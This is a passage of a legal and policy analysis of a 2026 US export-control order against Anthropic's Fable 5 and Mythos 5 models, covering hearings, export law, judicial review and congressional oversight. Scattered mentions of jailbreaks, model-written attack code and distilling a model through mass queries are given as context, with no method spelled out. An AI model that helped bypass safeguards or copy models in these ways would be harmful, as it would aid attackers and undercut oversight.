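A two-day hearing before the order would let the attack continue for 48 hours. Assuming that the order would stop it at once, the expected cost of waiting is:

90% × 48 hours × $10 million = $432 million

The agency should clearly act first. Delaying the order for a one-hour phone call to the developer would cost $9 million by the same method, so the delay would be worthwhile only if the call could prevent more than 60 percent of mistaken orders. Officials can avoid that cost by calling while they prepare the order, and the developer may be able to stop the attack sooner than they can.

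In the second case an evaluator reports that a model already on sale can disable the control systems of a power grid. The developer replies that the test accidentally gave the model the answer. Nobody has attacked anything. The agency is considering a 60-day withdrawal, which would cost $3 billion, and there is a 40 percent chance that the test is wrong. Suppose that two weeks of argument and retesting would reduce the chance of a mistaken order to 10 percent. The saving is:

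30% × $3 billion = $900 million

If the test is right, there may be a 1 percent chance that someone uses the model in those two weeks to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected cost of waiting is then:

60% × 1% × $10 billion = $60 million

In this case, the agency should hold the hearing first. It could justify skipping the hearing only if the chance of an attack during the two weeks were above 15 percent. This calculation leaves out the chance that a developer talks officials out of a justified order, which is one reason to have someone repeat the test instead of relying on argument alone.

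| | Live attack | Disputed test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A call during preparation if possible; a written order within hours | A written proposal two weeks before any order takes effect |
| Evidence | Within a day, the attack records and the reasons for blaming this model | At the start, the transcripts, the version tested, its settings and the scoring method |
| Deadline | A hearing within three days; the order lapses if the agency does not hold one | A written reply within a week, a repeat test in the second week and a decision at the end |
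| Decision-maker | A reviewer who did not issue the order and can lift it | An official outside the testing team, with results from a second evaluator |

The deadline in the first case is short because the developer loses $50 million a day, which it probably cannot recover. After three days the agency should also know much more about where the attack came from. In the second case, oral argument would help less than a repeat test, for the same reason that Eldridge's case did not need an oral hearing. If the dispute were about whether an engineer had lied, the agency should hear the engineer in person.

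The Constitution does not require a reviewer from outside the agency. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a medical board could investigate a doctor and then decide the case itself, unless there were special signs of bias. But the Anthropic dispute shows why a legislature should require an outside reviewer. Michael negotiated the contract, failed to get the terms he wanted and then wrote the assessment calling Anthropic a threat. Even an honest official in his position would find it hard to judge fairly whether the company was one.

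### Who gets a hearing

The developer has the clearest claim to a hearing, because the agency's order names it. That claim is weaker if the agency writes a general rule. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Denver's property owners had no right to individual hearings when the state raised all their valuations together. An agency that required every frontier model to pass the same test would likewise not have to give each company a hearing, though it would have to carry out any public consultation the law requires. It would have to give a company a hearing when it found that the company's model had failed.

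Customers may lose more than the developer and still have no right to be heard. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials decided that a nursing home no longer qualified for public money, so many residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. A hospital that loses an AI system because of an order against the developer is in much the same position. An agency would still be wise to hear from customers, since they know what would fail without the model and the developer may not. A statute could require a short period for written comments, which in an emergency could come after the order.

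Contractors are a harder case because the government may forbid them to use a product as well as forbidding the developer to sell it. Trade associations told Lin that Hegseth's announcement had left their members with terminated contracts and no clear guidance. The Justice Department later narrowed the section 3252 label considerably. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. With precise notice, many contractors would have known this without litigation. The CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling has increased the uncertainty again.

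Foreign users outside the United States have the weakest position. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A company in Paris that loses access to an American model therefore has to rely on its contract, its own government or a statute that lets it comment. The Fifth Amendment does protect foreign nationals inside the United States, because it covers any "person". The Canadian engineer in San Francisco who lost access under the June export order had constitutional rights, but would still have faced the objection that the order was addressed to Anthropic.

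## What courts can review

An agency can give a developer a fair hearing and still lack the power to issue its order. A US court may ask whether a statute authorised the order, whether the agency had adequate reasons, whether it took the steps the law requires, and whether it infringed freedom of speech. An agency that gave poor reasons or skipped a step can usually try again, but one that lacked statutory power needs Congress to grant it.

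Courts normally review federal agencies under the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act. A judge checks whether the agency examined the relevant evidence and connected it to its decision, and considers only the explanation the agency gave when it acted. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit partly overturned a ruling for the Pentagon, which had labelled a drone-maker a Chinese military company, because the Pentagon had not publicly stated its rationale, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*. Congress exempted export controls from this kind of review, so a challenge to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic depended mainly on whether the department had the power to send it. Without the exemption, the letter could also have been challenged on its reasons, because it named a danger without supporting facts.

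### Is using a hosted model an export?

Under the U.S. Code, an export includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals its technology or source code, or when someone shares these with a foreign person in speech or writing.

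A hosted model fits this definition badly. The user sends a prompt to the developer's servers and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The department also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the department's website.

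The rules on ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run. The deemed-export rule covers only source code, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code. The government could reply that a model's answers also give away its abilities, because someone can ask it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But because distillation takes so many questions, the risk better justifies limiting suspicious accounts than treating every question as an export.

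A better argument for the government is that some of the models' answers themselves count as technology. The U.S. Code defines technology to include intangible information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, could qualify. The department already controls some technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for people who report and repair flaws. This argument avoids the dispute about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. Its weakness is that Lutnick restricted two whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use.

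| Who does what | What the person receives | How well it fits the definition of an export |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco works with the weights | The model itself | Well, if the weights are controlled technology |
| A user in Paris obtains working attack code from the model | Information that may be controlled technology | Plausibly, if the code relates to a controlled item |
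| A user in Paris asks for a cover letter | Ordinary text | Poorly |
| A Canadian in San Francisco asks for a cover letter | Ordinary text | Worst, because a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code |

The government's strongest case is that Congress wrote a broad definition in 2018 so officials could keep up with new technology. The word "includes" suggests the listed examples are not exhaustive. The government can also argue that if a model can write attacks and its safeguards are unreliable, officials cannot know in advance which answers will be dangerous, so they have to control access to the model.

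The challenger's strongest argument is that companies relied on the department's advice to build a global cloud industry, and the department never withdrew that advice before the letter. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power, but the bill is weak evidence on its own. Legislators often pass bills to remove doubt, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is little evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

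Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have used an exception for widely disseminated software. If letting the public use Fable 5 counted as releasing the model, the government would have to explain why three days of public access had not already published it. The government could answer that publication requires freedom to pass the software on, which Anthropic's customers never had. Anthropic's argument would not apply to Mythos 5, which was never public.

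The challenger has the better case on the ordinary meaning of the words. The department could probably have defended a narrower order that covered the weights, or attack code sent to listed countries.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence and a statutory provision about emerging technology. The regulation lets the department act at once by sending an "is-informed" letter, but it covers military-intelligence users and uses in particular countries, such as China and Russia, so it does not obviously support a licence requirement for a user in Canada. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that earlier is-informed letters usually concerned dealings with specific parties that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction.

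The emerging-technology provision has no such list of countries, and it allows "interim controls" by letter. But under the U.S. Code, these controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through a process that includes a notice and comment period. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes this as an interagency process. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required.

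Kessler may be right about the military-intelligence regulation. To rely on the emerging-technology provision, the government would have to show that some earlier identification covered the two models, because it could hardly have consulted the public about them in the three days after their release. The military-intelligence regulation therefore allowed quick action and the emerging-technology provision allowed worldwide action, but Lutnick probably could not combine them to act both quickly and worldwide.

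### Why a judge might still uphold the order

The U.S. Code exempts the department's export functions from the APA's provisions on public consultation and judicial review. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called the department's actions under it "nearly impossible to challenge effectively in court".

A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the agency's power. *Ultra vires* claims are hard to win, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. The company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority, and a mistaken reading of the statute is usually not enough.

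FedEx challenged export rules that could make it liable for packages whose contents it did not know about. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), it argued before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the rules denied it due process and went beyond the 2018 export statute. It lost, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2022 that the department had not plainly misread the law. In an earlier case, *Defense Distributed v. United States*, as published by Midpage, a company wanted to post files for 3D-printed guns online. The court found that officials had at least a colorable basis for treating internet posts as exports. Unlike posting a file, however, letting foreigners use a hosted model does not let them download it.

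A judge could therefore think that the government misunderstood the word "export" and still let the order stand. A challenger's strongest argument would be that the government skipped a process the emerging-technology provision requires, because skipping a mandatory step is easier to call a plain violation than stretching a definition is.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". The company argued that it could not recover the ground it lost to competitors while Fable 5 was offline.

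According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded the limits of the 2018 export statute, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign transactions in emergencies. The exemption for export functions was an obstacle to the APA claim. For the IEEPA claim, Legion argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which the president may not use that law to restrict. But Lutnick had relied on the export statute, which has no such limit.

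Legion asked the judge to annul the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction to suspend it during the case. Anthropic was not a party. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic had an obvious reason to be polite, since it was negotiating with the department that could let it sell its product again.

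Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government never had to answer Legion's allegations in court.

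### Mootness and short orders

Federal courts may decide only live disputes. When the government withdraws an order, a lawsuit challenging it usually becomes moot, meaning a ruling would no longer change anything for the parties.

Two exceptions let a court hear a case after the disputed conduct has ended. If the defendant stopped voluntarily, the case continues unless the defendant shows that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the government's No Fly List after officials had removed him from it, because their assurance did not rule out putting him back for the same reasons. A court may also hear a case about conduct that ends too quickly to litigate, if the same party is likely to face it again.

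Legion could have used both. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes Lutnick's final letter, which reserved the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Judges take such possibilities seriously. Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot* reports that in September a federal judge in Virginia seemed unwilling to dismiss a challenge to an abandoned government fund, since officials might revive it in another form. But Legion had its model back, and a small company has little reason to pay lawyers to settle a question for the whole industry.

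The bigger problem was time. Legion sued on the 11th day of an order that lasted 18 days, and the government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint. A preliminary injunction can come sooner. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic sued on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures 17 days later. At that speed, Legion would have had a ruling on July 10, ten days after Lutnick lifted the controls. If Anthropic had sued on the day it received the letter, it would have had a ruling on June 29, one day before the controls ended.

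A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours, but few judges would release a model the government calls dangerous before seeing much evidence. A lawsuit may also pressure officials without a ruling. Lutnick partly relented three days after Legion sued, but talks with Anthropic were already under way, and there is no public evidence that the suit influenced him.

Courts are therefore a weak check on an order that lasts a few weeks, and officials who expect to lose can avoid a precedent by withdrawing the order. Congress could help by letting affected companies claim compensation, even a small fixed sum. A claim for money continues after the order ends, so a court would still have to decide whether the order was lawful.

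### The end of deference on legal questions

Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute even if they would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still give weight to an agency's opinion, especially if the agency has held it consistently.

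That principle favors the challenger on the meaning of "export". The department had held its view of cloud services since 2009 and departed from it in a letter to one company. But the Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's provisions on judicial review, from which export functions are exempt, so the government could argue that the decision does not change the weaker *ultra vires* test.

The end of *Chevron* deference would apply fully to an AI agency covered by the APA. If the FTC treated the release of a poorly protected model as an "unfair" practice, it would have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading of a law written long before such models existed. Under *Chevron*, a reasonable reading could have been enough. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define "frontier model" or require "appropriate" safeguards. A court would then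 check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion.

*Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of laws, and judges still defer to agencies on many technical facts. If an agency can show that a model writes working attacks, a court is therefore more likely to accept its finding that the model is dangerous than an inventive interpretation of its own powers. Congress should define the agency's powers clearly and leave the changing technical details to the agency.

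### The major questions doctrine

Courts are even more skeptical when an agency finds a very large power in an old or vague law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the environmental regulator from relying on a little-used section of a 1970 law to shift electricity generation away from coal.

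In February 2026, the Court ruled on tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. It held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this power does not include imposing tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. The decision makes it harder to read a large power into a general word, but it leaves open whether the doctrine limits a law about national security.

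Both sides could use this in a case like Anthropic's. The government would point out that it restricted two products from one company for less than three weeks, which is modest next to tariffs on most of the world's goods. The challenger would respond that, under the theory behind the order, answering a foreigner's question is an export, so the department could require a licence for almost any American AI service. An official had already told Axios that every model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. The objection is much stronger against a general licensing system than against a single letter.

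An agency whose powers come from old laws can therefore probably punish a company for lying about its safeguards, or restrict a particular transfer of model weights. Its legal position would be weak if it used the same laws to require approval for every frontier model.

### Speech

Lin's retaliation ruling concerned the government's reasons for punishing Anthropic. A developer or user could also argue that an order restricts speech directly, because it stops people from receiving a model's answers. Some appeals courts have treated source code as protected expression, but courts have not settled whether an AI model's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's words were speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

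If a model's answers are protected speech, the breadth of an order matters. The government has a strong interest in stopping a model from supplying attack code, and much of that code is closer to a tool than an opinion. A ban that also stops people from asking the model about history is harder to justify. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that could have closed TikTok in the United States, but Congress had passed that law after long study and aimed it at Chinese control of the company.

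### When a fine requires a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use an in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager for fraud. He was entitled to a jury because the fine was meant to punish and the claim resembled the fraud cases that juries had long decided.

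The right to a jury trial does not cover every penalty. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let an agency fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules without a jury, because Congress had created duties that did not exist in the common law. *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it. The government also has more freedom to proceed without a jury in areas such as customs and immigration, where officials have historically decided cases themselves.

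| Penalty or order | Is a jury likely to be necessary? |
|---|---|
| A fine for lying to customers about a model's safeguards | Yes, because the claim resembles fraud |
| A fine for failing to maintain a way to shut a model down | Uncertain; the duty is new, as in *Atlas Roofing* |
| A fine for breaking an export order | Perhaps not, given the government's traditional control of foreign trade |
| An order to shut down a model | No, because it does not make the developer pay a penalty |

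The export statute lets the Commerce Department appoint administrative law judges or borrow them from other agencies, so a company that defied an is-informed letter could be fined without a jury trial. The company could then ask a court to decide whether the jury right recognized in *Jarkesy* extends to export penalties.

Appeals courts have disagreed about whether an agency can fine a company that can get a jury only by refusing to pay and waiting for the Justice Department to sue. The Federal Communications Commission fined mobile carriers this way for failing to protect customers' location data. In 2025 one appeals court threw out AT&T's $57 million fine, while two others upheld fines against Verizon and T-Mobile. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the AT&T and Verizon cases.

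The safest design for an AI law would make the agency sue for penalties in an ordinary court. This would be slower, but a fine punishes past conduct, so it seldom has to be immediate. The agency could still order a dangerous model offline before suing.

### National security and the facts

Judges defer on national security because officials have intelligence and experience that courts lack, and because a judge's mistake could cost lives. The D.C. Circuit relied on this reasoning in April when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's supply-risk label on Anthropic. The court was concerned about "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. At a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess the defense secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US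 Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Lin, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, also accepted that she owed the government deference. But she compared its stated reasons with what officials had written and done at the time, and concluded that the two did not match. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon, agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but objected that she gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty about its supplier.

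That objection is fair when a decision depends on a prediction. A judge is poorly placed to decide whether Chinese intelligence would exploit a weakness in Fable 5, or how much risk the country should accept for a useful product. But a court can test whether a prompt gets past a safeguard. An expert it appoints can run the prompt on the same version of the model, and on a rival's model for comparison, while the judge reads the NSA's analysis in private. Courts seldom get such direct evidence about a security threat, and they have less reason to defer when they do.

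## How legislatures hold the agency to account

A legislature can examine an order on its own initiative and ask whether it was wise, while a court must wait for someone to sue and can decide only whether the order was lawful. In roughly ascending order of force, the US Congress can write letters, hold hearings, issue subpoenas, commission audits, withhold money, reject nominees, let powers expire and pass new laws. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, members of Congress relied mainly on the two weakest tools, letters and hearings, and got partial answers.

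### The letter of June 18

Six days after the order, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions, which Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked what evidence the department had required and what "principled distinctions" it drew between Anthropic's models and others with similar abilities. They took no position on whether Fable 5 was dangerous. They requested a response by June 26 and offered to hold a classified session if necessary.

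An agency does not have to answer such a letter. The Justice Department argued in a 2017 opinion that individual members have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee delegates it to them, so an agency that answers does so out of courtesy or political caution. All four signed only as members of Congress. On the day of their deadline, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to lift part of the restriction, but there is no public record of a written reply to the members.

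Agencies can also fail to act on letters from more powerful members. S&P Global reports that Republican Bill Huizenga asked in July why the department's export bureau had not acted on a nine-month-old letter from four committee chairmen about risks in sectors such as subsea cables.

On August 4 five Democratic senators tried again with a letter to six senior officials, including Lutnick. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, gives the text. The senators repeated the questions about authority, evidence and lifting the restrictions, and asked how a company could rebut a finding or appeal. They also asked about model changes that officials request informally when an export restriction may follow, and how the government records those requests. The question about informal requests is shrewd because Anthropic made its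 promises to the government while the department controlled its newest product. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No answer to this letter is public either.

### Kessler's testimony

At a hearing, legislators can ask follow-up questions when an official's answer is vague. Officials usually attend voluntarily, because the committees that invite them also write their agencies' laws and influence their budgets. Lying to Congress can be a crime, but a witness who declines to answer usually risks only the committee's displeasure unless it issues a subpoena.

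Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July to discuss his budget. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks". When Jayapal asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said assessment was the job of another part of the department and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The committee did not learn what the evaluation of Fable 5 had found.

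Kessler explained more directly why he thought the order had needed no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. This answered only part of the members' question, because they had also asked about the government's separate process for identifying emerging technologies, which includes public notice. Comparing the letter with a licence application does not settle whether that process applied.

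Ami Bera, another Democrat, doubted that the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that developers who ignore the path in the June 2 executive order now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. The order describes a voluntary framework, but Kessler publicly told Congress that the bureau could back it with export controls.

| Subject and question numbers | What the four members asked | Public reply by early December |
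|---|---|---|
| Authority (1, 2) | Which laws Lutnick relied on, and whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process | Partial: Kessler said that an is-informed letter needs no interagency review, but did not address public notice |
| Evidence (3, 4) | The facts behind the military-intelligence risk, the tests, and who took part in them | Almost none: Kessler mentioned an evaluation without describing it |
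| Equal treatment (5, 12) | Whether other models had the same abilities and faced the same standard, and whether other developers would get such letters | None on the comparison; on future letters, only Kessler's remark about "tools" |
| Notice (6, 7) | When officials first warned Anthropic, and whether it received the facts and a chance to fix the problem | None from the department; the press has conflicting accounts, mostly from unnamed people |
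| Conditions for lifting (8 to 11) | The criteria and timetable for restoring access or granting a licence, and who decides | Partial: Lutnick's letters to Anthropic show what satisfied him once, but set no general test |

Axios reported that Lutnick's letter of June 26 referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" and to appropriate safeguards. A developer that received a similar order could not work out from this what to do.

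### Powers to compel an answer

Letters requesting information can carry more force under export law. The 2018 export statute requires the department to hand over information it has obtained under the export regulations when the chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee asks for it. The minority can therefore act without the majority's consent, which is rare in Congress. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) describes how Senator Elizabeth Warren used this power on July 23 to demand documents about controls on AI chips.

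Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, could have demanded the file on the Anthropic order in the same way. The department might have answered that an NSA analysis or a call to the White House was not information "obtained" under the export regulations. The statute also restricts what a committee may publish from confidential material, so Warren might have learned the reasons for the order but not been free to repeat them.

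Congress can demand more with a subpoena, including internal emails and the testimony of a named official. The Supreme Court confirmed in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress may compel testimony to help it legislate. An official who defies a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt and jailed for up to a year. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president. When the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in 2012 over documents that President Barack Obama had withheld under executive privilege, the department declined to bring charges.

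A committee can also sue to enforce a subpoena, but this can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. The restrictions on Anthropic, by contrast, lasted 18 days. A subpoena is therefore useful for reconstructing a decision and deterring the next one, but it cannot stop an order that is in force.

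The majority party normally controls subpoenas. In June the president's party ran both chambers, and no committee is publicly known to have subpoenaed the department over the order. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will chair the committees from January. Senate chairs differ in their subpoena powers, however. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress Congressional Committees* (2025), a guide from an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, notes that Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted to issue subpoenas alone, as the chair of the homeland security committee could.

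Congress can also ask the Government Accountability Office to audit the agency. The office has a legal right to most agency records and can sue to obtain them, although the president can keep some intelligence records from it. An audit often takes a year and ends in recommendations that the agency may reject. An audit would suit a question that nobody in Congress has time to research, such as how many is-informed letters the bureau has sent and whether it applied the same standard each time.

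### Money, appointments and new laws

When Kessler testified, the export bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Congress can refuse the increase or attach conditions to it. For example, it could forbid the bureau to spend money enforcing an order against an AI model unless the bureau had given two committees the evidence within ten days. Spending the money without meeting that condition would be illegal, so the condition is a much stronger demand than a letter.

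A threat to refuse the whole increase is less credible, because the same bureau polices exports of advanced chips to China, and many of its critics want it to do that more strictly. Still, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked Kessler whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

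The Senate has its best chance to extract promises before it confirms an official. Senators can ask a nominee to commit to answering letters, and a single senator can slow the vote until an agency produces documents. A nominee's promise has no legal force after the vote, and Congress can then remove the official only by impeachment. The head of the testing center does not need Senate confirmation.

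An expiry date makes an agency return to Congress and defend its powers, but only if the executive cannot use another law to keep them. An earlier export law expired in 1994 and, after a brief revival, again in 2001. Presidents kept its controls in force by declaring an emergency under another statute. Congress gave the 2018 law no expiry date, so the department does not have to ask Congress to renew the power it used against Anthropic.

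Congress's strongest tool is a new law. It could settle whether remote use of a model is an export, or require the agency to give reasons for every emergency order. The president can veto such a law, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress once avoided the veto by letting one chamber cancel certain executive decisions, but the Supreme Court struck that down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A later law lets Congress vote quickly to overturn agency rules, but it probably would not have helped here, because it excludes rules that apply to a particular company and the president can still veto the result.

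Congress could also make a smaller change by requiring the department to send two committees, within a day, a copy of any letter that changes what a company may do and the evidence for it. This would close a gap that the June order exposed without delaying urgent orders. Under the U.S. Code, the president must notify two committees before any amendment to the export regulations and explain the reasons. Lutnick used a letter to change what Anthropic could do and amended no regulation, so this duty did not apply. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

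### Police patrols and fire alarms

All of these tools require somebody in Congress to notice a problem first. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways this happens. In police patrol oversight, Congress takes the initiative and examines a sample of an agency's work, using routine hearings, studies and inspections to find and deter violations. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets rules that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency does, complain, and seek help from courts or Congress. Legislators then respond to the complaints.

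McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a rational legislator would rather respond to complaints about an agency ("fire alarms") than routinely inspect its actions ("police patrols"). They were replying to scholars who had noticed that Congress did little patrolling and concluded that it neglected oversight. They reasoned that patrolling takes up scarce time on actions that trouble nobody, and misses many harmful ones because it covers only a sample. With alarms, the people who are harmed do most of the searching, and the legislator gets the credit for helping them. The argument depends on people being able to tell that an agency has harmed them and being organised enough to complain.

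Congress found out about the Fable order mainly because Anthropic announced it on the night it arrived. Millions of users could also see that the model was gone. By the following Tuesday, according to CyberScoop, members of both chambers were responding with skepticism and caution. A smaller developer that needed the department's goodwill might have accepted its restrictions silently, and Congress might never have heard of them.

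Secrecy about tests weakens the alarm much more when the agency errs in the other direction. If the NSA or the testing center misses a dangerous ability, the public sees no loss. The testers, the developer's staff and outside experts could spot the mistake, but the testers work under classification or confidentiality agreements, the developer wants to sell its model, and the experts cannot criticise a test they have not read. In June, officials paused the center's public reports on American models, which were among the few things that might have led an outsider to complain.

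Congress needs to check AI tests routinely, even if it can rely on outside complaints to oversee most other agency work. Congressional staff with security clearances could read a random sample of test reports every few months, including reports on models that the government did not block. Publishing test methods and overall results would help outsiders spot some problems, and a protected channel would let whistleblowers report others.

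### Whether hearings change what agencies do

Some evidence suggests that oversight hearings make agencies less likely to repeat their mistakes. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Brian Feinstein, 2018) compared agency "infractions" that became the subject of a hearing with similar ones that did not, and found that those given a hearing were about a fifth less likely to recur. If half of a group of infractions would otherwise have recurred, an effect of that size would reduce the share to about 40 percent.

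That is a respectable result for a tool with so little formal power, but the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of hearings from other influences. Hearings will look more effective than they are if committees choose problems that are already in the newspapers or that an agency can easily fix, and less effective if they choose the most stubborn problems. Hearings also usually coincide with other pressure on the agency, such as a budget threat from the same committee.

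The finding also applies better to some AI problems than to others. Repeatedly missed deadlines for reviewing models would resemble the recurring failures in Feinstein's study. The Fable order, by contrast, was a single decision by officials who thought they had acted correctly. A month after the controls began, Kessler defended the procedure and indicated that the bureau might use the same tools again. One case proves little, but it suggests that hearings work less well on disputed policies than on acknowledged mistakes.

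Hearings can also affect an agency through the president's popularity. In *Investigating the President* (2014), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler combined opinion polls with data on more than 3,500 investigative hearings between 1953 and 2006. Twenty extra days of hearings in a month were associated with a fall of roughly 2.5 percentage points in the president's approval rating. Scandals could cause both the hearings and the fall, so the researchers also ran a survey experiment. People reacted more strongly to an accusation of misconduct when it came from a congressional committee than when it had no link to Congress. A president who expects to lose approval may restrain an agency before a committee acts. This gives Congress some influence over an order that courts cannot reach in time, but mainly when the subject interests voters.

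Some hearings are meant chiefly for voters. Ju Yeon Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021) used human ratings and machine learning to score statements in 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016 for "grandstanding", meaning sending political messages instead of seeking information. Park found that minority members grandstanded more when one party controlled the government, and that grandstanding was more common in committees on subjects where the president has most of the power, such as foreign affairs. Kessler's hearing fits both descriptions. Even so, two minority members, Jayapal and Bera, drew out most of what the public learned from Kessler about the order.

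### Secrets, expertise and divided committees

Members of Congress can usually see classified material if a committee arranges it, but the executive branch controls much of the access, and members' staff need clearances. A classified briefing can inform members but make it harder for them to act. If Lutnick had accepted the four House members' offer of a classified roundtable, they might have learned what the NSA found, but they could not have told their constituents whether it justified the order. The request for an unclassified answer with a classified annex is the better model, because it makes officials decide which facts need protection. The U.S. Code already uses that format for a report to Congress on export controls.

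Congress also has few people who could judge a technical answer. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions. The Government Accountability Office has since built up a science and technology team, but it serves every committee on every subject. A committee that received a complete report on Amazon's jailbreak would need an expert to judge whether the test was sound, and the most readily available experts work for developers.

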